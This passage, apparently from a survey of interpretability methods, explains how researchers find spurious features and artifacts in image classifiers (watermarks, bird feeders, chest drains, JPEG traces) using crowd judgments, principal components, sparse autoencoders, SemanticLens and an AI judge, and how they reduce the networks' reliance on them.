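Crowd workers then judged each pair of a class and a unit. One panel on their screen described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. A second panel showed the five images that most activated the unit among those assigned to the class, the same images with a heatmap of the unit's response, and copies altered to activate the unit more strongly. Workers decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and had to give a reason. Five workers judged each pair, and the unit's feature counted as spurious if at least three chose a separate object or the background.

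The wording of the question affected the answers. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers using this definition marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognizable. Asking instead whether the feature is part of the object avoided this problem.

The study covered five units for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 pairs. Workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common among the fourth and fifth units than among the top three, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search may need more than five units per class.

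*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 pairs (13%) spurious, in 357 classes. One unit seems to respond to mountains, which workers judged spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but essential for "valley" and "volcano". An outlier detector can't make this distinction between classes because it gives each unit a single score.

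A second study tested whether five images are enough to identify a feature. For each pair of class and unit, Singla and colleagues took the class's 260 training images that most activated the unit, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers a sample spanning that range. For 96% of the essential features but only 87% of the spurious ones, most workers saw the same feature throughout the sample. A unit's top images are thus somewhat less reliable for identifying spurious features, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

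### Testing the features with noise

To find out whether other networks use the features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions. If $m$ is the heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, and $z$ is random noise, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and $\sigma$ sets the strength. They chose $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the picture easy to recognize. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of "drake" images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any essential feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Larger regions receive more noise in total, but the researchers found similar trends when they equalized the amount.

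Averaged over the classes, however, noise did about as much damage in essential regions as in spurious ones. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues object that the noise test doesn't show whether a spurious feature is harmful, meaning that it can trigger the class on its own. For example, a network may become less certain about a drake when the water is noisy, yet never mistake plain water for a drake.

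### Components instead of single units

Neuhaus and colleagues also found that the five most important units for a class often have nearly the same top images. For "badger", three of the five units had exactly the same five images. The ranking allows this because several units that respond to a badger's face can all have high average activations. The duplicates take places that a spurious feature could have filled. Workers also judged some duplicates inconsistently, calling three units for "groom" spurious and a fourth essential, although all four had very similar images.

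To get more varied candidates, Neuhaus and colleagues replaced single units with combinations of units. For each training image of a class, they listed every unit's contribution to the class score, $\psi_j(x) = w_{cj}\,a_j(x)$. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these lists vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If $v_l$ is the $l$-th direction and $\bar{\psi}$ the average list, the component's contribution to the score of an image is

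$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l \cdot \big(\psi(x) - \bar{\psi}\big)$$

The class score is exactly the average score for the class plus the sum of all the $\alpha_l(x)$. Because the directions are at right angles, two components rarely have the same top images.

Looking at variation also makes a rare artifact easier to find. Suppose a watermark unit contributes 10 to the score on 4% of a class's images and nothing on the rest, while a unit for the object contributes about 3 on every image, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The watermark unit's average contribution is 0.4, so it would rank far below the object unit by importance. But its variance is 3.84, compared with 0.25 for the object unit, so a principal component is much more likely to capture the watermark unit.

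For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variance, generated a synthetic image for each one from a plain grey start, and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's synthetic image, its five top training images and the heatmaps, and counted the component as spurious only if all three pointed to something other than the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and removed any the two disagreed on, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

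This is about half the number that Singla and colleagues reported, partly because the criteria were stricter. Each list has entries that the other lacks. Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 classes with a confirmed harmful feature. Singla and colleagues had reported no spurious feature for 46 of them.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

One of the new features was a bird feeder. About 15% of the training images of "hummingbird" clearly show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The component's synthetic image contained a feeder but no bird, which suggested that a feeder alone might be enough for the network to classify an image as "hummingbird".

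Neuhaus and colleagues checked this with real photographs. They ranked the 9 million pictures in the public OpenImages collection by the component's contribution $\alpha_l$ and looked through the top 625 that the robust network labelled "hummingbird". They kept those that contained no hummingbird and that three ordinary networks also labelled "hummingbird". Many of the remaining 77 pictures showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders imitate such flowers, so the researchers added pictures of feeders from Flickr. Some of these showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still labelled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. The same procedure found 179 pictures without a freight car that all four networks labelled "freight car", because many freight cars in the training images are covered in graffiti.

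These photographs are stronger evidence than the noise test, because they contain no artificial changes and the object is absent. But the researchers kept only pictures that fooled the networks, so the counts don't show how often graffiti or a feeder causes an error. In a smaller test without this selection, which gives a rough idea of the error rate, the robust network labelled six of ten feeder pictures "hummingbird", eight of ten pictures of canalside buildings "gondola", and seven of ten pictures of American flags "flagpole".

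The researchers also assembled a benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features. It measures how well a network's probability for the class separates real examples from pictures with only the spurious feature. An ordinary ResNet50 had an average AUC of 0.85. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, had an AUC of 0.80 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The larger version has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as flags and bird feeders, so training penalizes a network for confusing them with the object.

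A model can have a high AUC and still make many errors. For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, the second version of ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill". The AUC was high because the model was usually less confident about these pictures than about real quills.

Once a person has marked a component as spurious, its effect is easy to reduce. Neuhaus and colleagues subtract its contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

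$$f_c^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S_c} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

where $S_c$ is the set of spurious components for the class. The correction raised the robust network's average AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, without any retraining. In the smaller test, the number of feeder pictures labelled "hummingbird" fell from six to three, and no flag picture was labelled "flagpole" any longer.

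### Comparison with outlier detection

The table compares the two projects with the search of ResNet18 that Bykov and colleagues carried out with DORA.

| | Outlier units (DORA) | Important units per class | Components per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people inspected | 6 units | 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit | 10,000 components |
| Judged spurious | 1 | 630 | 322 |
| Human time | Not reported | About 310 hours | About 13 hours, plus a second check |
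| Images needed for the search | None | Labelled training images | Labelled training images |
| Evidence that the feature affects a class | Predictions on synthetic images | Importance score and noise test | Photographs with only the feature |

The figure of 310 hours is an estimate. Singla and Feizi paid workers 10 cents per task, which came to about $8 an hour, so each judgment took about 45 seconds. At that rate, five judgments for each of 5,000 pairs would take 312 hours and cost $2,500. A single expert took only 13 hours, but a company auditing a medical network might find that harder to obtain than 310 hours of crowd work.

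Outlier detection requires far less inspection than the other projects, but much of their extra labour goes into examining every class. This lets them find common features such as water and twigs, which outlier detection could overlook because many units in a layer may detect them. They can still miss units, possibly including some watermark detectors, that contribute a little to hundreds of classes but don't rank near the top for any of them.

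Ranking units for a class also requires images of that class, whereas DORA requires none. However, an important unit affects the class score by definition, while an outlier unit may have weights near zero. An auditor could therefore combine the two approaches by calculating the importance of each outlier unit for every class before deciding which to inspect.

### When the inspector doesn't know the artifact

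Feeders and graffiti are easy to recognize when they appear across a row of pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted harder artifacts and tested whether common explanation methods would reveal them. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds. For each flawed network, the training images of one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

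They confirmed the flaw by adding the artifact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the artifact's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every artifact and class. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, rankings of the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a user-supplied concept.

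Heatmaps highlighted the tag in images that contained one, but they also did so for normal networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, the similarity between the heatmap and the tag's outline (1 is a perfect match) was 0.71 to 0.88 in the flawed network and 0.73 to 0.81 in the normal one. Seeing the tag highlighted was therefore little help in judging whether the network used it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but the user had to think of testing for the tag. Both methods had difficulty with the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it directly.

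Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
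|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed network, though heatmaps and TCAV raised some doubt, lowering the median from 4 to 3. With a warning, only TCAV led people to clearly reject it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the artifact is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, since an explanation can contain information about an artifact without a viewer noticing it.

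None of these experiments tested the top images of units. Top images have a clear advantage over heatmaps, because the search for them covers the whole dataset and can bring the tagged images together. A heatmap reveals a tag only if the user happens to choose an image with one. A blurred background would probably still be hard to notice. If all of a unit's top images had one, many people would see only ordinary portraits of dogs.

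### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a similar test for synthetic images. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50, each of which made the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as a jaguar-skin texture over the whole picture. Four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the network label a photograph "cicada". The researchers altered one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. On validation images, the patches worked at least 92% of the time and the objects 31% to 43% of the time.

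The researchers then used nine tools to generate or select images that should reveal the triggers. Participants saw ten images from a tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. The best single tool led to the right answer 49% of the time, and no tool revealed the style triggers. Real artifacts could be harder to find, because an auditor would have no list of options and, as Casper and colleagues note, networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

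In tests by Casper and colleagues, visualizations based on Fourier parametrization, which DORA also uses, gave no convincing evidence of success. Images for units inside the network were less helpful than images for the logit unit of the wrong answer. To choose the inner units, they doubled the activation of each unit in the feature-extractor layer on validation images and kept the ten that raised the class score most. They suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that images for ten separate units add distracting features.

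The way Casper and colleagues chose the units may also have contributed. Most validation images contain no trigger, so a unit that detects one would hardly activate, and doubling its activation would change little. Importance scores have the same weakness when an artifact is missing from the images used to calculate them. They did not test an outlier detector, which might have found such units.

The best tools came from research on adversarial attacks. These tools generate patches that make the network give the wrong answer when pasted onto many different pictures, so every candidate patch is known to affect the output. A synthetic image generated for a unit only has to activate that unit, whether or not this affects the output.

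*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, an improved generator of such patches, beat the 49% record. Competitors also had to identify four more triggers that the organizers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four.

One of these was *TextCAVs* (2024), which needs no pictures of the concepts it tests. It learns to translate CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction. To narrow down thousands of words, *TextCAVs* compared the altered network with an ordinary ImageNet network and looked for words that affected only the altered one. The other successful entry also compared the two networks. Comparing networks is a good way to find deliberate tampering, but it would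 not reveal a watermark detector that every network trained on ImageNet has learned. The competition's style triggers also remained largely undetected.

### Cues that people can't see

Some artifacts are invisible even in a row of top images. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that networks such as CLIP judge the similarity of two pictures partly by how they were taken and stored. The traces include the camera model and the settings of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail.

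Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. In a collection of 40 million captioned web images with camera records, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, because photographers stand far from the players. A network that learns to recognize football can therefore use the traces a lens leaves in an image as evidence of football.

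To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They recompressed the training images and varied the share that received their class's setting instead of a random one. As this share grew, an image's JPEG setting became easier to recover from the trained ResNet50 and interfered more with its object recognition. When the share was high, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and compression.

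The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, although only the JPEG settings had changed. It seems to have learned to use fine pixel traces in general. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, information about these traces peaked in the middle layers and then declined. In a network trained on data with a strong correlation, this information kept increasing up to the last layers, which auditors usually search.

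Stojnić and colleagues measured this information across whole layers, so it isn't known whether single units specialize in it. If a unit did respond to long lenses, for example, its top images might be full of footballers, and a worker would reasonably but wrongly judge its feature essential to a football class. DORA's synthetic images might contain the relevant pixel patterns, but these would look like noise, which the usual methods for making such images look more natural try to suppress.

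An auditor can look for such units without seeing the traces. They can recompress the same photographs at several JPEG settings and record which units respond, much as Bykov and colleagues did with added characters. They can also compare the camera records of a unit's top images with those of the whole dataset. Both tests require someone to suspect the cue first.

A network's sensitivity to compression and camera traces is easier to reduce than to locate. When Stojnić and colleagues randomly changed the colours of training images, blurred them and turned some grey, a ResNet50 became much less sensitive to both kinds of trace. Its accuracy on a test set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. For networks that were already trained, they added one linear layer and trained it to hide the JPEG setting. This also reduced sensitivity to other traces, including some from the camera, with little or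 no loss in object recognition.

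## Units with several meanings, and automated judging

The methods described so far work best when each unit detects one thing, but many units respond to several unrelated things. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the units they inspected did so. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by storing each concept as a direction, a particular combination of activations across many units. One unit then contributes to several directions, so any of the corresponding concepts can activate it.

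Researchers have developed ways to separate a unit's meanings. Some also use AI models instead of people to judge what each unit or feature shows.

### What averaging does to a unit with two meanings

Suppose a layer has three units. W detects watermarks, D detects dogs, and M responds equally to both, so half of M's top-activating inputs show watermarks and half show dogs. Each unit has an activation of 4 on images of what it detects and 0 on other images. Each row of this table is one unit's layer-wise RAV, the average activations of all three units on that unit's top-activating inputs.

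| Inputs of | Activation of W | Activation of D | Activation of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (watermarks) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D (dogs) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| M (half of each) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

M's RAV of (2, 2, 4) matches neither concept, nor any of M's inputs, which each produce (4, 0, 4) or (0, 4, 4). The EA distance from M to each of the other units is 0.26, while W and D are 0.50 apart, so M seems to detect something halfway between a watermark and a dog.

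The watermarks are harder to notice if dog units are common. With 20 identical dog units instead of one, M is 0.14 from each of them but 0.54 from W. A pure watermark unit would be 0.65 from the dog units and could stand out, but M would probably look like a slightly unusual dog unit.

Synthetic inputs can hide one meaning completely, because each run of gradient ascent may reach only one of the two concepts. Bykov and colleagues generated three images for each unit in CLIP. If both concepts were equally likely, all three images would show dogs one time in eight. A person looking at natural inputs has a better chance of noticing the two groups, but the distances would already have determined which units they inspect.

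### Splitting a unit by what causes its activation

One remedy is to divide a unit's top inputs into groups before averaging them. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) group the images by which units in the layer below caused the activation. They hypothesize that a unit has several meanings because several circuits pass through it. A circuit is a set of connected units that together perform one task, such as recognizing fur.

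The method starts with the 100 images that most activate unit $k$. For each image, it calculates how much each unit $i$ in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the two units' activations, and the derivative measures how much $A_k$ changes when $A_i$ changes slightly. A lower unit therefore contributes only if it is active and unit $k$ responds to it. Each image has a list of contributions, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these lists into a chosen number of groups. Each group becomes a "virtual unit", and a new image belongs to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

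In the example above, units that detect pen strokes might activate M on the watermarked images, while units that detect fur activate it on the dogs. The images would then form two groups, and the RAV of the watermark group would be (4, 0, 4), the same as that of W.

Dreyer and colleagues found units with several meanings in the last layer before the class scores of several ResNets trained on ImageNet. One unit responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and another to both lipstick and boars. Other units had only one clear meaning, such as lines or the structure of coral.

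An earlier method grouped the images by the activations of the unit's own layer, which also reflect things in the picture unrelated to the unit. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images had very different activations because some contained aeroplanes and others boats. These objects did not affect the contributions because they did not help activate the unit.

To compare the two methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. PURE separated the crops more clearly than the earlier method for every number of groups they tried, from two to five. However, k-means always returns the requested number of groups, even for a unit with a single meaning. They also used CLIP in place of human judges, and they tested how well PURE separates meanings, not whether it helps people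 find artifacts. PURE can't recover a watermark that is missing from the unit's top 100 images.

### Replacing units with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the units of a whole layer with new features, instead of splitting one unit at a time. If $a$ is the list of a layer's activations, the SAE first encodes it as a longer list of features $z$, then decodes $z$ to reconstruct the original list:

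$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ hold learned numbers, and $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature represents. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

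The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Other designs limit the number of active features directly. If an SAE works as intended, a watermark and a dog activate different features, even when the same units represent both.

Like a unit, a feature outputs a number for each image, so a researcher can collect its top-activating inputs in the same way. When the SAE processes an image patch by patch, the researcher can use the feature's highest activation across the patches as its activation for the image.

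### How far the features can be trusted

A good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

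This is a serious problem for finding rare artifacts. The true features ranged in frequency from about one in 16 samples to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each SAE recovered the most frequent features and no others, the three weaker designs would miss anything rarer than about one sample in 30 or 40, and the best would miss anything rarer than about one in 1,100. A watermark on one image in a thousand would be near the limit even for the best design.

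Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on language models. They compared normal SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parameters at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored almost as well on the usual measures. For example, they scored 0.87 on how well a language model could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. High scores on such measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

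Tests of vision SAEs give similar reasons for caution. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. Of the measures they tested, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Making an SAE larger sometimes made its features correspond less closely to the attributes.

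In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score vision features automatically. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model described every patch. The language model then read the descriptions and activations for five of a feature's top images and named the concept they shared. It used this name to predict the feature's activation on each patch of five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

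Across 27 combinations of SAE design, network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. It didn't correlate strongly with any of the other measures of SAE quality, and most of those measures didn't correlate strongly with one another. To check that the captions mattered, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them between patches, which reduced the average score in one setting from 0.35 to about zero.

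They also compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people on two features, one for branches and one for water. The scores correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, but with so few images the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.87. Poor captions can also lower a score. If the captions omit a faint watermark, the language model can't name it as the shared concept, even if the feature detects it perfectly.

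In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues tested automatic naming on medical scans. They trained sparse autoencoders on two networks' outputs for 909,873 CT and MRI images. A medical AI model described each feature from five of its top images. In a separate run, the same model ranked five descriptions by how well they fitted those images. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of 100 features in one network and 70 of 100 in the other. Guessing would give 20 of 100.

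These were the 100 features per network that responded most consistently to particular organs, and the four wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random. The test therefore shows that a description fits better than a random alternative, but not that it identifies the cause of the activation. A feature that responds to the edge of the scanner table could pass with the description "CT of the abdomen" if the table edge appears mainly on abdominal scans. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by medical experts a key next step.

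Even a correct description of a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about vision features whose top images look coherent, and recommends changing a feature and observing the effect on the output.

### EA distances between sparse features

None of these SAE studies calculated EA distances between features. Pahde and colleagues note that a search for outlier units can easily be extended to directions, which would include those an SAE learns. Synthetic inputs may work better for SAE features than for units in transformers, given the results of Yamauchi and colleagues.

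However, sparsity could make the distances less informative. Since few features are active on any one image, most entries in a feature's RAV would be near zero, and two RAVs would often have no large entries in common. Most pairs would then be about 0.707 apart, which would make an artifact feature hard to detect with LOF.

### Comparing units with written descriptions

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use SemanticLens to look for spurious units by comparing each unit's top images with written descriptions of concepts. They make the comparison with a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP that represents images and text as vectors in the same space.

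The first step is to find the images that most activate each unit, usually 30, and crop them to the part that caused the activation. The foundation model $F$ then turns each crop $x$ into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

where $E_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$. Next, the user writes a list of valid concepts for a class and a list of spurious ones, and the foundation model turns each phrase into a vector $t_c$. The unit's alignment with the spurious list is its similarity to the best-matching phrase, minus its similarity to an empty description $t_\varnothing$:

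$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{spurious}} \big[\cos(t_c, \vartheta_k) - \cos(t_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)\big]$$

The alignment with the valid list has the same form. A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation measures how much each unit contributes to predictions of the class. The user then looks for units that contribute a lot and align with the spurious list.

The user therefore describes the concepts to search for in text. This takes much less work than marking every lamp or watermark in a dataset, as Network Dissection does, but the user still has to think of each concept. To find concepts the user missed, a person can inspect the units that match neither list and add whatever they find to the lists.

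Averaging causes the same problem here as in a RAV. The vector for a unit that responds to both watermarks and dogs lies between the two concepts and may match neither description well. Dreyer and colleagues measure how mixed a unit's meanings are by splitting the vectors of its crops into two clusters, summing each cluster, and calculating 1 minus the cosine between the sums. The result is 0 if both clusters point the same way and rises as their meanings diverge. Their measures of interpretability correlated at more than 0.74 with human judgments in studies with over 200 participants. By the clustering measure, units in the small ResNet18 had more mixed meanings than those in larger ResNets, perhaps because it has fewer units for its concepts.

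The foundation model can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues found that watermarks make CLIP more likely to recognize cartons, so a CLIP-based comparison might match a watermark unit's images to "carton" instead of "watermark". Results from newer and better-performing versions of CLIP generally matched human judgments more closely.

### The ox audit

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to examine how a well-trained version of ResNet50 recognizes the ImageNet class "ox". They compared its units with a list of expected concepts, such as horns, hooves and grass. Among the units that matched nothing on the list, they found ones for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Many of the dataset's ox pictures show farmers ploughing with oxen, and others have palm trees in the background or a watermark. The watermark unit was also important for "safe", one of the classes that Bykov and colleagues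 had found to be sensitive to Chinese characters.

The researchers then wrote a list of valid concepts, including "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and a list of spurious ones, including "palm tree", "cart", "indian person" and "copyright watermark". Several of the units that contributed most to the ox score aligned with concepts on the spurious list.

To test whether these concepts affect the network's answers, they used an image generator to make pictures showing only spurious features. When a picture showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, but only one of these, the ox score separated it from real photographs of oxen with an AUC above 0.98, so a single concept rarely produced an ox-like score. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes for more than half of the pictures.

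A comparison with VGG-16, an older network, supports the finding about palm trees. SemanticLens found units for carts and savanna in both networks but a palm tree unit only in the ResNet. When the generated pictures of people pulling carts had palm trees instead of savanna, the ResNet's ox score changed much more than VGG-16's. The test may be flawed, because the image generator could have learned the same associations and added an ox to some pictures. Anyone repeating the test should check for this.

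Dreyer and colleagues also compared the same ResNet's units with lists of valid concepts for 26 other classes. In every class, some important units did not match a valid concept. A unit for snow contributed to "shovel", and one for children contributed to "screwdriver". A unit can also fail to match because someone left a valid concept off the list, so these results don't mean that all 26 classes are badly flawed. The researchers tested the effect on the output in detail only for "ox".

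### Artifacts in medical images

Medical images contain many artifacts that could mislead a classifier, including rulers, skin markings, borders and printed text. Dreyer and colleagues applied SemanticLens, with a foundation model trained on skin lesions, to a VGG-16 melanoma classifier. They found units for measurement scales, blue plasters and reddened skin, and these units contributed to the classifier's predictions.

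Switching off 40 of the 512 units in the last layer before the class scores did little to solve the problem. Accuracy on images without artifacts improved slightly, but accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by more than 20% when the researchers tinted them red. The remaining units evidently still carried much of the information about the artifacts. Only retraining on images with added artifacts greatly reduced their effect.

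Pahde and colleagues instead represent a known artifact by a direction in a layer. They start with a few images of the artifact and train a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction $h$, and every remaining image $x$ gets the score

$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's list of activations. A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects their labels, and repeats the process with the new labels. In this way, the researchers found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that the existing labels had missed. The choice of layer mattered, since directions for pacemakers worked in late layers but failed in early ones.

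This procedure requires someone to find the first few examples. An outlier search can find them, but it is less reliable for artifacts that dominate a class. The timestamp that Pahde and colleagues planted, and the noise they added to one channel of some heart recordings, may not stand out clearly as outliers. They suggest grouping a class's images by the features the network uses, which can reveal an artifact even when the network relies on it for most of the class.

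### An AI model as the judge

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues had an AI model look for spurious features in chest X-rays. The classifier's task was to recognize a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. To make this shortcut as easy to learn as possible, the researchers chose 1,152 training images from CheXpert in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

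They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the outputs of a network pretrained on X-rays and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of patients. For each feature, they gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 a montage of the five X-rays that most strongly activated the feature, with the relevant patches highlighted. Claude described what the patches showed and scored how spurious the feature was, from 0 for clear evidence of a collapsed lung to 10 for a clearly spurious cue. Claude had no access to drain labels or to the feature's relationship to the diagnosis.

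The researchers tried two sets of instructions. The first mentioned the problem with drains and asked for a separate tube score, and 24 features scored at least 8 on it. The second asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 features had a spurious score of at least 8. Besides drains, these included features for heart monitor leads, image borders and text printed on the X-rays. The text features show that writing is a realistic cue in this collection, and Bykov and colleagues had already found that text detectors survived fine-tuning on it.

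The two lists shared 18 features, so the general instructions missed six of the 24 tube features but found 20 others. An auditor who doesn't know the artifact can use only the general instructions, which seem to work reasonably well for objects visible in a montage. Claude would probably have as much difficulty as human judges with cues invisible to the eye. Fel and colleagues did not report having radiologists check Claude's scores for the 120 features.

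The researchers did test whether the selected features were useful for correcting a classifier. When trained normally on the 1,152 images, the classifier was only 33.3% accurate on the hardest of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain (each present or absent). Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%. They then used the features Claude had selected to estimate which directions represented the shortcut, and penalized the classifier for relying on those directions. Several versions of this method matched or exceeded 56.0% without balancing the classifier's training data.

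The test set had only 25 patients for each combination, so a single patient changed the accuracy by 4 percentage points. The procedure also relied on drain labels more than the selection of features suggests. The researchers used these labels to balance both the 600 other X-rays from which they estimated the directions and the validation set on which they chose the best settings, so an auditor with no information about drains couldn't repeat the whole procedure.

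### Connections between features in transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for spurious features through the connections between features in different layers of a vision transformer. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to imitate the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks inside most transformer layers. It turns each MLP's input into sparse features and predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones.

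After training, the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has a fixed weight:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{l} d_{s,l}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_{s,l}$ is what feature $s$ adds to the output of layer $l$, the sum covers the layers between the two features, and $e_t$ is the pattern that activates feature $t$. A large weight means that $s$ can strongly activate $t$.

To find spurious features for a class, the researchers pick a feature that strongly influences the class score and examine the earlier features that feed into it. They also count how often each pair of features is active together on pictures of the class from three datasets. If an earlier feature has a large weight but is rarely active together with the class feature, they call it spurious, because the network relies on something that seldom accompanies the object. If the weight is large and the two are often active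 together, they call the earlier feature causal.

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this method identified graffiti as spurious for "freight car" and bird feeders as spurious for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already confirmed both links in other networks with real photographs. The agreement is encouraging, but two known examples don't show how many false alarms the method produces. Chen and colleagues themselves observe that interference can create large weights between features that are rarely active together and have little effect on each other in practice. The search could easily mistake such pairs for spurious links.

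The method can also miss the most consistent artifacts. If every X-ray of a collapsed lung showed a drain, a drain feature would nearly always be active with the class feature, and the method would label it as causal. Combining three datasets reduces this risk only if the artifact is less common in some of them.

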